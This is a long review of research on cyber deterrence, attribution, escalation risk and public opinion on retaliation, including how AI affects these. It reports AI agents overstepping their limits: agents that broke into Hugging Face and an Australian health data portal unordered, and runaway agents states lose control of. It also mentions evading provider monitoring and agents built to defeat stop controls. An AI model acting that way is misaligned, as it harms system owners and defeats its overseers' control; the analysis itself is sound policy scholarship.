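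If North Korea becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects Russia, China and Iran less. Those three then face less retaliation for their own attacks and make more of them, without coordinating. Wolitzky told MIT News that a government that always blamed Russia and China first would let North Korea and Iran attack without fear of punishment. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, which he co-wrote for The National Interest, concluded that deterring cyberattacks is a global problem rather than a series of separate contests with each adversary. The effect is limited because suspicion is relative. If every state doubled its attacks, each would look about as suspicious as before.

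By the same logic, a hacker should imitate a state that already attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and recognize, because the defender will readily believe that state is guilty. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Attackers can also copy the distinctive style that helps investigators recognize another group's attacks.

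### Better attribution can backfire

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, provided that the defender can identify the culprits at least as well as before. Baliga and colleagues also show that a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it cannot attribute confidently enough to retaliate, because such attacks, once detected, make the evidence against everyone else less clear.

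They illustrate the danger with an invented case in which Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, but any attack that clearly looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough that attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes too unsure to retaliate against Israel. In the end Iran never retaliates and both rivals attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

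A defender can also weaken deterrence by seeking too much certainty. Suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of its attacks. When it is missing, they begin to doubt that a suspicious event was an attack at all. The chance of retaliation after ambiguous evidence falls from two thirds to one third, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. Both examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, so an improvement kept secret cannot weaken deterrence this way.

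In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, because the defender either uses it or responds as it would have anyway. Adding a milder option can weaken deterrence, because a government with doubtful evidence might settle for sanctions when it would otherwise have ordered an airstrike, and attackers would know this. Baliga and colleagues see some support in these results for the spirit of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. But they assume that the defender would want to retaliate once it was sure of the culprit, which Perkovich doubts in the nuclear case. Their model also leaves out the harm of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

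The defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. Once an attack has happened, retaliation can no longer prevent it, so a government that weighs only the remaining costs and benefits retaliates too little. With commitment, every attacker in the model attacks less often, but the best policy does not increase retaliation in every case. In one example, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time, whether its evidence is ambiguous or strong. With commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The firmer response to strong evidence prevents so many attacks that an ambiguous signal becomes more likely to be a false alarm.

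This counts against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, and against concentrating threats on the most aggressive states. Extra threats help most against the states that are easiest to deter, for instance because their attacks are easy to trace or their economies are vulnerable.

This kind of commitment could ease the trap Sagan describes, because it would also bind a president not to retaliate on weak evidence. Governments would have to announce how sure they must be before using force, but their public declarations focus on how much damage would justify a response.

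### Tolerating an attack, or bluffing

Victims sometimes identify an attacker but say nothing. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modelled the choice between blame and silence as a "blame game". Some attackers are vulnerable, meaning that blame or the response that follows would hurt them. A victim that blames an invulnerable attacker looks weak or invites further harm, but silence also has drawbacks, such as public anger.

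An uncertain victim should assign blame if its confidence that blame will hurt the attacker exceeds (C − n)/(g + C), where g is the gain from successful blame, C is the loss from blaming an attacker it cannot hurt, and n is the loss from doing nothing. When n is 0, the formula has the same form as L/(L+G). With g = 1, C = 3 and n = 0, the threshold is 75 percent. If public anger raises n to 1, the threshold falls to 50 percent. If voters punish hesitation more than mistakes, a government under pressure may therefore act on evidence it would have considered too weak a week earlier.

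A country cannot deter an invulnerable attacker, however good its forensics are. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not accuse Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond. Even a much stronger country could be in a similar position if it were considering airstrikes in response to an attack by Russia or China, which have nuclear weapons.

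Edwards and colleagues also write that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. That seems too strong even in their model, where a vulnerable attacker may attack a victim that is unlikely to know whom to blame but hold back from one that knows. They do find a benefit when both sides improve. A state that cannot trace attacks expects to be attacked and may attack first, so a large gap in attribution skills makes conflict more likely.

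An attacker also has to guess how strong its victim is. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) studied a defender that can announce its ability to retaliate but cannot prove it. In some equilibria (stable combinations of strategies), these announcements deter attacks even though they are unreliable. In an earlier draft (2019), they observed that major powers advertise their readiness to use cyber weapons although nobody can verify it, as France did in its 2019 cyber strategy.

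Military threats largely avoid this problem, but the ability to trace an attack is also hard to demonstrate, and governments have a reason to exaggerate it. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them. An attacker might have suspected that he was exaggerating but could not have been sure.

None of the numbers in these models come from a record of real attacks. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* draws on policy experts and published work to estimate what five countermeasures cost, how well they dissuade attackers and how much damage they prevent. It then simulates 1,000 variations of a cyberattack on infrastructure. Varying the estimates shows which ones matter most, but an expert's estimate of what dissuades a foreign leader is still a guess. The model also assumes that, apart from direct costs,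 one side's loss is the other's gain. This assumption fits military retaliation poorly, because retaliation can leave both sides worse off.

### Why large attacks may be easier to trace

Jon Lindsay, Gartzke's co-author, is more optimistic about deterring attacks on high-value targets. His 2015 paper *Tipping the Scales* concluded that deterrence works for these, while defence is the better investment for lesser targets. A government will spend far more to identify whoever shut down a regional grid than to catch someone who defaced a website. The grid attack also takes longer and involves more people and preparation, so it leaves more evidence. Many unpunished small attacks are therefore a poor guide to whether a large one would go unpunished.

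Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, adds that severe attacks strengthen the victim's resolve and that few suspects are capable of them. His main argument is that retaliation may not require identifying the attacker. An attacker that wants to coerce a government has to reveal its demand, and the victim can then threaten interests connected to that demand. For example, if a NATO country secretly attacked Russia, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members valued without knowing which of them was responsible.

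This works only for coercion. A state that blacks out a port to delay troops in the first hours of a war need not demand anything, and a saboteur can pretend to want what someone else wants. Blagden accepts that retaliation against shared interests could hurt innocent states and civilians. This harm is the loss L in the victim's rule, and it could be large. Such retaliation would also be hard to reconcile with the law of self-defence. A state that expects an ally to attack anyway has less reason to hold back, because it would suffer the retaliation either way.

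Blagden is more convincing when he argues that political context helps identify the culprit. An attack during a dispute, followed by a demand that only one government would make, is good evidence against that government. But even a victim that is certain who attacked may be unsure what the attacker intended. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* points out that cyber operations have several stages and purposes and cause harm indirectly, which makes an attacker's culpability hard to judge. Malware that spreads from one company to hundreds might be a deliberate attack on an economy or a narrow operation that spread further than intended, and a proportionate response depends on which it was.

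### What AI changes

There is little direct research on how AI affects attribution. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviewed dozens of features of cyber conflict, including the difficulty of quick or exact attribution, and found no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Lohn called the individual assessments preliminary. The models can at least show which changes in attribution would matter.

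Technical evidence is less useful for identifying an attacker when hackers share tools. If one state's hackers are four times as likely as another's to use a particular program, finding it quadruples the odds that they attacked rather than the other state's hackers. Once both can obtain the program and are equally likely to use it, finding it no longer changes those odds. Ordinary hacking tools already create this problem, but AI agents could extend it to the whole operation. If several groups use the same agent to choose targets, write code and move through a network, their habits will start to look alike.

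Deliberate imitation is a worse problem, because it makes the evidence point to the wrong attacker. Investigators have traditionally looked at the language of comments in the code and at a group's working habits. An attacker could give a model published reports on a group and have it copy these details more consistently than a person could. By the reasoning of Baliga and colleagues, the groups with the most distinctive styles would attract the most imitators. Evidence from spies or intercepted conversations is harder to fake with AI-written code, so governments with good intelligence would lose less of their ability to identify attackers than those that depend on forensics.

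AI may also increase the number of suspects, which is the most direct threat to the optimists' case. Suppose the victim finds evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the true culprit carried out the attack as if any other suspect did. If there are two suspects who seemed equally likely beforehand, the victim is now 80 percent sure of the culprit. With three such suspects the figure is 67 percent, and with five it is only 50 percent, which is too low to justify even sanctions in the earlier example. Blagden's argument about severe attacks depends on few groups being able to carry them out. If AI makes up for a shortage of experts, as Sulmeyer expects, the number of such groups will grow, though probably more slowly for attacks that require detailed knowledge of one site.

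AI can also help investigators, because it can search logs and compare malicious code much faster than human analysts. Speed matters because a government may have to decide whether to retaliate while the power is still out, and because force is easier to justify legally while it can still stop an attack. AI companies can also see how people use the models they host, which is how Anthropic found a spying campaign in September 2025, but attackers can avoid this monitoring by running a model on their own computers.

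Faster analysis would strengthen deterrence if it reduced false alarms or identified culprits more accurately. It might weaken deterrence if it mainly uncovered more intrusions that nobody could attribute, as the invented Iranian example shows. Detection may also become harder. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, said in Axios' *The Big One* that AI makes attacks harder to spot because they blend into normal operations.

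The victim's rule also assumes that a government knows how reliable its evidence is. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI that both carries out and detects attacks, and gives human decision-makers the confidence to act. In the nuclear example, the threshold is 99 percent. If an AI system reports 99.5 percent confidence that a suspect is guilty but is right in only 95 percent of such cases, a strike that appears justified has an expected loss four times the value of punishing the guilty. Similar overconfidence would matter much less for sanctions, because the threshold is far lower and a government can lift them after a mistake.

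On balance, AI probably makes governments less certain who is behind cheap attacks on common devices. When a state with an obvious motive launches a large attack on a well-studied target, intelligence and political context may still be enough to justify a conventional response. Neither the models nor the available evidence suggests that AI will help governments become confident enough for a nuclear response.

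### Attacks that nobody ordered

All these models assume that someone weighed the risks and chose to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Information Age reported in November 2026 that another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal in June. No government had ordered either attack, so there was no decision to attack that a threat of retaliation could have influenced.

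Retaliation could still affect how carefully a state controls an agent beforehand, but the incentive is weaker. In the first example, a deliberate attacker expected to lose 30 units to airstrikes. Suppose a state can reduce the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 2 percent by supervising its agents more closely. If an accident would bring the same expected retaliation, better supervision reduces the state's expected loss by 0.08 × 30, or 2.4 units. A threat strong enough to prevent a deliberate attack may therefore do little to make a state more careful.

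Accidents would also make deliberate attacks easier to hide. Each additional runaway agent is another possible explanation for a blackout, which makes every government a little less suspect. The logic of Baliga and colleagues suggests that some governments would then attack more. A guilty government could claim that it had lost control of an agent. If victims accepted that excuse, other governments would use it, but if they never accepted it, they might go to war over an accident.

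One response is to hold a government responsible for attacks it could have prevented. Edwards and colleagues describe how Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza in 2008. Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, responsible for any further attacks. In their model, Hamas restrains the group if it has more to lose than to gain, and they report that it usually did. But Hamas could still influence Islamic Jihad after the warning, whereas a state that has lost control of an AI agent may have no way to stop it.

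Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, told Axios that a state already inside systems critical to food and water might cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent. He also said that states know the United States might respond outside cyberspace. Such a threat might deter a state from using its access without persuading it to give that access up, so the risk of an accident would remain. After an accident, investigators might identify the right country with near certainty and still wrongly conclude that its leaders had chosen to attack. Those leaders could admit the accident and offer to help restore the water supply, but doing so would reveal access they had worked to hide, and the victim would have little reason to believe them.

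## How a reprisal could lead to a wider war

A government that answers an attack on its power grid with an airstrike hopes to end the conflict, but the outcome depends on how the other side interprets the strike. Strategists have described several ways a limited exchange could grow into a war that neither side wanted, possibly a nuclear one. No such war has happened, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about what leaders would do. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists 21 ways hacking could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. He considers nuclear war very unlikely through any of them and rates only four as plausible, because many of the others require several more things to go wrong.

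### When the other side hits back

Suppose North Korean hackers shut down part of the American grid, hundreds of people die, and the United States bombs the hackers' headquarters. To protect its pilots, it also destroys nearby radars and air defences. North Korea's leaders must decide whether this is a punishment or the start of a campaign to remove them. If they expect a campaign, they have a reason to use their few nuclear weapons before American bombs destroy the weapons. Defense One's *How to Keep a Cyberattack from Turning into Nuclear War?* (2018) warned of such a sequence and noted that North Korea had declared it could use nuclear weapons first to protect the regime.

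In this example, each side responds only to the other's last attack, and nobody thinks that a cyberattack deserves a nuclear response. A threat of conventional retaliation can therefore carry some nuclear risk even if the government making it would never consider using nuclear weapons over a blackout.

The example assumes that North Korea would mistake a limited strike for an attempt to destroy the regime. But the regime would almost certainly be destroyed if it used a nuclear weapon, so leaders who want to survive have good reason to absorb the strike or reply on a small scale. Lindsay uses the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for a state that uses nuclear weapons because it expects to lose a war, and thinks only leaders who accept great risks or reason poorly would do this. The United States could also keep its strike small and announce that it was over, though a smaller strike punishes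 less.

### Networks shared by nuclear and conventional forces

Some satellites and communication networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that strategists call entanglement. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) explains how this overlap could cause inadvertent escalation, in which actions escalate a conflict though nobody meant them to. For example, during a conventional war, China might hack an American military network to slow American bombers, and the malware might spread into a system that also carries nuclear orders. If the United States found it, it might suspect that China was preparing a nuclear attack and issue nuclear threats. China would then have to consider whether the United States was about to strike first.

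Spying could have the same result, because investigators may not have time during a crisis to tell it from preparation for an attack. A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear network also knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it would rarely learn during a crisis that a satellite had seen through its camouflage.

Leaders may even suspect an attack when there has been none. If they believe that an opponent can hack their nuclear forces unnoticed, finding no sign of a hack will not reassure them. They learn that a warning of incoming missiles was false when no missiles arrive, but they may never be able to rule out a hack. Acton adds that if a command system fails because it is old, its operators may prefer to blame hackers.

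The overlap between nuclear and conventional forces varies by country and is partly secret. According to Acton, every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon. The United States uses some of its warning and communication systems for both purposes, and China and Russia may do the same. Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable their country's nuclear forces are to cyberattack. Three of them wrote that Russia's strategic command systems are isolated and probably not vulnerable, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new non-nuclear threat to nuclear forces.

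Attacks on civilian infrastructure can raise the same fears. *Cyber Threats and Vulnerabilities to Conventional and Strategic Deterrence* (Montgomery and Borghard, 2021) cites Austin Long's warning that an attack on power supplies could weaken a country's forces or make its government suspect that hackers had entered military networks too. An attacker might cause a blackout only to put pressure on civilians, but the victim might see it as preparation for war. The reprisal could cause a similar misunderstanding if it destroyed a communications centre that served both the hackers and a missile force.

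A government that discovers such an attack might instead become more cautious. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that the government has learned it is weaker than it thought, which gives it a reason to compromise. They worry more about attacks that the victim never notices.

### Advantages that the attacker cannot reveal

An attacker that reveals its hidden access to a network loses that access, whereas a nuclear power can display its missiles without weakening them. The attacker therefore cannot use its access to coerce the victim. Gartzke and Lindsay call this problem the cyber commitment problem.

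A reprisal could rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose countries A and B are disputing territory worth 100 units to each of them. Each thinks it has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 30 units by fighting, so each values war at 0.5 × 100 − 30, or 20 units. Any division that gives each country more than 20 units is better for both than war.

A then secretly disables much of B's nuclear command system. A now expects to win nine times out of ten and lose only 5 units in the fighting, so it values war at 0.9 × 100 − 5, or 85 units. B knows nothing about the hack and still expects 20 units from fighting, so it will concede at most 80, and no division satisfies both. If A revealed the hack, B would have reason to concede more but would also start repairing the system.

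States have sought this kind of advantage before. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing an American Cold War programme called Canopy Wing. Its planned methods included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to send Soviet forces false commands.

However, the example greatly understates the expected losses from nuclear war. If A thought there was even a 5 percent chance that B could still destroy a city, and valued the city at 10,000 units, its expected loss would grow by 500 units and it would prefer any settlement. A would have to be almost certain that the hack had worked, which is hard to justify. Acton considers a "kill switch" for an opponent's nuclear forces fanciful, because states have several command systems and could find other ways to send orders. He thinks the most an attacker could hope for is a "pause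 button".

Lindsay accepts that such an operation would be very difficult, but considers this scenario the most dangerous of his 21 because even leaders who reason clearly could choose war. He thinks the risk is greatest when a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a much stronger state, as North Korea faces the United States.

A threat of military retaliation may make the problem worse, because a state that expects airstrikes in response to its cyberattacks has a reason to hack the aircraft and their command networks first. Montgomery and Borghard report that between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the American weapon systems then under development. In some tests, operators didn't notice the testers even though they made no effort to hide, partly because unexplained crashes were normal. If an adversary had also broken in unnoticed,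 the United States might threaten airstrikes without knowing that its aircraft would fail.

### A third party between two rivals

In a catalytic war, a third party's action causes two others to fight. During the Cold War, some American strategists imagined that China might secretly fire nuclear weapons at one or both superpowers so that they would destroy each other. Acton calls those fears absurd because China would have suffered too. He finds an accidental catalytic war more plausible today, since China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks.

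Suppose the United States finds malware in one of these networks during a confrontation with China over Taiwan. North Korea put it there months earlier to gather information. Investigators need weeks to establish this, but the president has only hours to respond, and treats China as the culprit because the two countries are already in a confrontation.

This scenario depends on the president acting before the investigation is finished. Acton concedes that leaders who know their evidence is doubtful may respond less forcefully. Lindsay adds that anyone who suggests a third party might deliberately provoke a nuclear war has to explain why it would expect to benefit. That objection is strong for most governments, but an accidental intrusion needs no motive. A runaway AI agent like OpenAI's could mislead two governments in the same way if it entered a military network during a crisis.

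### Faster attacks and delegated decisions

Both misunderstandings are more likely when leaders are short of time, and AI may give them even less. If an agent can go from first intrusion to opening circuit breakers within minutes, a utility cannot wait for an engineer to approve every defensive step. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that existing rules assume people will be central to such decisions, and that this assumption fails when defence operates at machine speed.

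Letting software disconnect a substation is fairly safe, but letting it attack the suspected source of an intrusion is much riskier. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt AI agents for both "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. If two rival countries used such agents, one side's agents might disable a server that seemed to be the source of an intrusion. The server might belong to the other side's military, whose agents would respond by disabling something more important. By the time the two leaders learned of the exchange, each could have evidence of several attacks that neither had ordered.

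Acton warns that a state afraid of losing contact with its nuclear forces might also authorize officers in advance to launch without further orders, a practice called predelegation. Officers could then mistake a local communications failure for an attack, and more people would be able to start a nuclear war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* also found a link in its wargames between cyber vulnerabilities and both predelegation and automation. Acton adds that a state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of its weapons because it fears that hackers could use the locks to block an authorized launch.

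A fast attack does not usually require fast retaliation. An airstrike does as much damage a month after a blackout as an hour after it, so a government can automate its defences and still take its time deciding whether and how to retaliate. The exception is an attack that might destroy its ability to retaliate. The temptation to delegate that decision is therefore strongest for nuclear forces, where a mistake would be worst. But governments can resist it. The United States once gave some commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons and, by Acton's account, no longer does.

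### The case that cyber operations do not escalate

Erica and Shawn Lonergan, who both served in the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, think these dangers have been greatly exaggerated. By 2023, rivals had carried out hundreds and perhaps thousands of cyber operations against one another, but Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) found in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that none had led a state to respond with military force. They give four reasons for this.

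The most serious operations take a long time to prepare and often fail, so a leader who wants to escalate during a crisis may have nothing suitable ready. Their effects are usually limited and temporary, so the victim does not have to respond with force. Secrecy lets both governments avoid a public confrontation while tensions ease. Finally, an intruder who disrupts an enemy's network is likely to lose access that is valuable for spying.

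Lonergan and Lonergan's most striking example is NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017 and that caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. Seven allied governments waited until February 2018 to jointly blame Russia, and the only visible punishment was sanctions on a limited number of people. Lonergan and Lonergan also argue that cyber operations can calm a crisis, because a leader under pressure to act can order a hack instead of an airstrike. In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022), Erica Lonergan wrote that the war in Ukraine had reinforced the record of restraint.

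Lonergan and Lonergan make one narrow exception in the chapter *Plausible Escalation Scenarios for the Future* (2023). A cyber operation that seems to threaten a state's weapons, above all its nuclear command and control, could cause escalation, especially once a war has begun. Acton worries about this situation, although Lonergan and Lonergan stress that it is still hypothetical and depends on many conditions.

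Their evidence is strong on whether cyberattacks lead to military reprisals in peacetime, but much weaker on what happens after a reprisal, because there were no reprisals to study. The evidence also creates a problem for supporters of military threats. If states almost never answer hacking with force, the danger of escalation is small, but attackers also have little reason to fear an airstrike.

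Other scholars doubt that the record applies to a crisis. In *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022), an exchange published by Gambrill and Schroeder, Michael Fischerkeller accepted that cyber operations do not escalate in day-to-day competition. But he saw no evidence that this holds when two states are close to war, and he expected the pressure of a crisis to make unintended escalation more likely. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). Because cyber operations seldom cause casualties, states can use them to release pressure in calm periods. When war already seems likely, states are tempted to use their best cyber weapons early, while surprise is still possible, and their opponents are less willing to tolerate an attack.

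### If AI makes attacks larger and more reliable

Two of the Lonergans' reasons depend on cyberattacks being hard to carry out and limited in their effects. AI is already making them easier to carry out. If it eases the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, more governments will have an attack ready when a crisis begins. There is less evidence that attacks are becoming more damaging, since those on utilities in 2026 mostly caused short disruptions. NotPetya suggests that states can tolerate very large economic losses, but it is a poor guide to how they would respond to thousands of deaths.

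Attackers may become less reluctant to give up access that is useful for spying. An intruder who spent two years getting into a power company will hesitate to lose that access for one blackout, but would lose much less if AI agents could get back in within a week. Secrecy will probably restrain governments for longer, because AI makes attacks harder to trace and gives cautious leaders an excuse to wait, although a government can keep quiet about stolen files much more easily than about a city without electricity.

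Past restraint may also have depended on human operators. Just Security credits it partly to operators who calibrated their attacks and could pause or stop them. It does not expect autonomous agents to change states' basic reasons for restraint, but expects more frequent and more damaging attacks on military systems, with failures that people understand less well. Lawfare raises the opposite possibility, that AI could make low-level cyber campaigns effective enough to substitute for war.

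The Lonergans' argument probably still applies to most peacetime attacks, because leaders will have strong reasons not to start a war over a temporary loss of service. It assumes that an attack's effects are limited, so it would not apply to one that caused mass deaths. Their exception for military systems will matter more if AI agents make intrusions into those systems common.

### Proposed restraints

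Acton thinks governments should start with steps they can take without agreement from other states. The head of government should personally approve any operation against another state's nuclear forces or their command systems, and should always be offered an alternative that leaves those systems alone. Specialists in the adversary's leadership should help judge the risk, because the people who plan cyber operations are generally not trained to predict how a foreign leader would react. A state can also keep no record of where its mobile missiles are, so that spies cannot find them that way. The United States already does something similar with its missile submarines on patrol, whose exact positions only their crews know.

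States could also promise not to hack one another's nuclear command systems at all. Lindsay doubts that states could believe such promises, because hacking depends on deception and a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Acton replies that the fear of being caught and hacked in return could enforce the agreement. He points to the 2015 US-Chinese agreement on trade secrets, after which American officials saw less Chinese activity. Deciding what the promise would cover is a harder problem. If it included every satellite and network that nuclear forces share with conventional ones, armed forces would have to give up useful targets in a conventional war, but leaving those systems out would not prevent the misunderstandings that entanglement causes.

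Just Security proposes that states commit not to use autonomous AI agents against nuclear command systems, and that senior officials approve other high-risk operations after a written risk assessment. It also recommends technical controls for stopping an agent, but warns against relying on them alone because governments would build these agents to defeat such controls.

Direct communication would reduce several of these dangers. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and Acton describes it as the modest beginning of a process that eventually let each side inspect the other's nuclear forces. A similar line could let a government say that its airstrike was over, or that it had lost control of an AI agent. The other side might not believe the message, but would have a reason to wait for more evidence before retaliating.

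## Survey experiments on support for retaliation

An attacker may doubt that a president would order airstrikes over a blackout if it expects voters to object. No cyberattack has killed thousands of people, so researchers study how the public might react to one by describing a hypothetical attack to survey respondents and asking how the government should respond.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read versions of a story that differ in one detail. Half might read that hackers destroyed a power station and half that bombers did, with the same number of deaths. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike, on average, in age, politics and everything else. If one group is more supportive of airstrikes, the changed detail is the likely reason, which an ordinary poll could not show.

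### Attacks on a power plant

Just before the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review came out, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described one of these experiments in Good Authority. They had recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of the nine scenarios listed in Schneider's slides, an attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon against an American power plant, causing economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. This let Kreps and Schneider compare attacks that did the same harm by different means.

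When the hypothetical attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one. If the nine groups of respondents were about equal in size, each had only about 120 people, so the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks has a margin of error of about 13 points. The overall pattern is more reliable, because Kreps and Schneider found that respondents were generally less willing to retaliate for cyberattacks than for physical attacks with the same consequences.

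They suggested several reasons for the difference. People may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, because none has happened. They may expect the attacker to be harder to identify. Deaths from a failed grid or water supply would come days later, and the attack may seem less terrifying without bombs or bullets. The first reason would no longer apply after a cyberattack with mass casualties, so the 42 percent might be a poor guide to how Americans would feel afterward.

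Kreps and Schneider concluded that Americans would consider a nuclear counterattack excessive and that this would weaken any nuclear threat. Their article gives percentages only for airstrikes, so it doesn't show how strongly respondents opposed nuclear retaliation. But if fewer than half of respondents would support even airstrikes after thousands of deaths, a majority seems unlikely to support a nuclear strike.

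### A firebreak between cyber and physical attack

In a survey reported in a 2019 journal article, Kreps and Schneider found that respondents cared about the means of an attack as well as its effects. If only effects mattered, a thousand deaths from hacking would bring the same demand for retaliation as a thousand deaths from bombing. The result suggests that the public is reluctant to cross from cyber to physical conflict. Kreps and Schneider call this dividing line a firebreak, the term nuclear strategists use for the gap between conventional and nuclear war.

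The firebreak makes war less likely after a cyberattack, but also makes threats of military retaliation less believable. Kreps and Schneider wrote that deterrence depends on the public's willingness to escalate, "which appears lacking in the cyber domain" (quoted in Marks 2019, *The Cybersecurity 202*). Many respondents would not even support hacking the attacker in return, often because they feared that the United States, which depends more on the internet than its adversaries do, would suffer more in a long exchange.

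In the slides *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, Schneider (2020) described how a firebreak based on the means of attack rather than its effects creates a difficulty for American strategy. The United States wants its own operations inside rivals' networks to stay below the level that brings violent retaliation, but it also wants rivals to expect severe punishment for a devastating cyberattack on Americans. Such a firebreak helps with the first aim but hinders the second, because it also shields devastating cyberattacks from retaliation. Schneider proposed drawing the higher line at violent effects on citizens, infrastructure or nuclear forces.

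She also listed what strengthens such lines, including treaties with penalties, agreed definitions and long precedent, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. The line between cyber and physical attacks has much less of this support and may last only until the first cyberattack that kills many people.

### How much deaths matter

Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found that deaths greatly increase support for military force. They recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk and told all of them that US intelligence blamed Russia for a cyberattack. In some versions the hackers stole either $3 billion or $30 billion from banks, and in others they caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants that killed either hundreds or thousands of people.

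Respondents seemed to care much more about whether an attack had killed people than about how many it had killed. Support for airstrikes was about 32 percentage points higher after the meltdowns than after the thefts. About a third of respondents supported airstrikes overall, so roughly half must have done so after a meltdown and fewer than a fifth after a theft. The larger version of the attack raised support by almost 4 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

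The 32-point difference reflects more than deaths, because a meltdown is also more frightening than a theft and contaminates land for years. Still, about half of the respondents supported bombing Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. Some wrote that they worried about escalation, and Kreps and Das suspect that Russia's arsenal made people more cautious. Support for retaliation might therefore be higher against a country without nuclear weapons, such as Iran.

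*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment that more cleanly separated the effect of deaths from the effect of the means of attack. It involved 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. All but a control group watched realistic television news reports of a terrorist attack on a railway. In the lethal version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the other, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Some viewers heard that the terrorists had used hacking, and others that they had used conventional means.

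Viewers then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes from 1 to 6. Support was as high after a lethal cyberattack as after a lethal conventional attack. It was lowest after the non-lethal cyberattack, by about 0.4 points. That difference is modest, since support rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each point to the right on a seven-point political scale. Shandler and colleagues found that anger explained much of the demand for retaliation, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. Viewers wanted to retaliate even though the news reports did not identify the attackers.

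These results cast doubt on the firebreak. Kreps and Schneider found a gap between cyber and conventional attacks even when thousands died, but Shandler and colleagues found no gap when seven people died. However, Shandler and colleagues asked about terrorists, whom people may be more willing to attack. Their scale also combined missile strikes with cyber strikes, so a high score did not necessarily mean support for missile strikes. The effects came mainly from Britain and Israel, and the type of attack made no clear difference to how much retaliation Americans wanted.

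Americans may want strong retaliation for severe economic damage even when no one dies. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once and estimates the effect of each. Americans generally preferred to respond to a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but wanted harsher retaliation as the damage and deaths increased. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* reports that respondents thought billions of dollars of economic damage deserved about the same response as several deaths. The type of target, whether a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less. This suggests that a long blackout that ruined businesses but killed few people could still bring demands for a strong response, though not necessarily a military one.

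### Doubt about who did it

The models of uncertain attribution imply that the more force a government uses, the surer it should first be of the culprit. Kreps and Das tested whether the public agrees by telling respondents that Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible. The wording made no appreciable difference to support for any response. Support for sanctions, a cyberattack or airstrikes rose by about 6 points when respondents read that both parties accepted the intelligence assessment.

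The lack of an effect may come from the wording, because many people may not distinguish "probably" from "almost certainly". *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), on which Shandler also worked, describes an experiment with 2,025 Americans in which less certainty did reduce support for retaliation. The reduction was larger when the suspect was a diplomatic ally than when it was a rival, and it also varied with the respondent's party.

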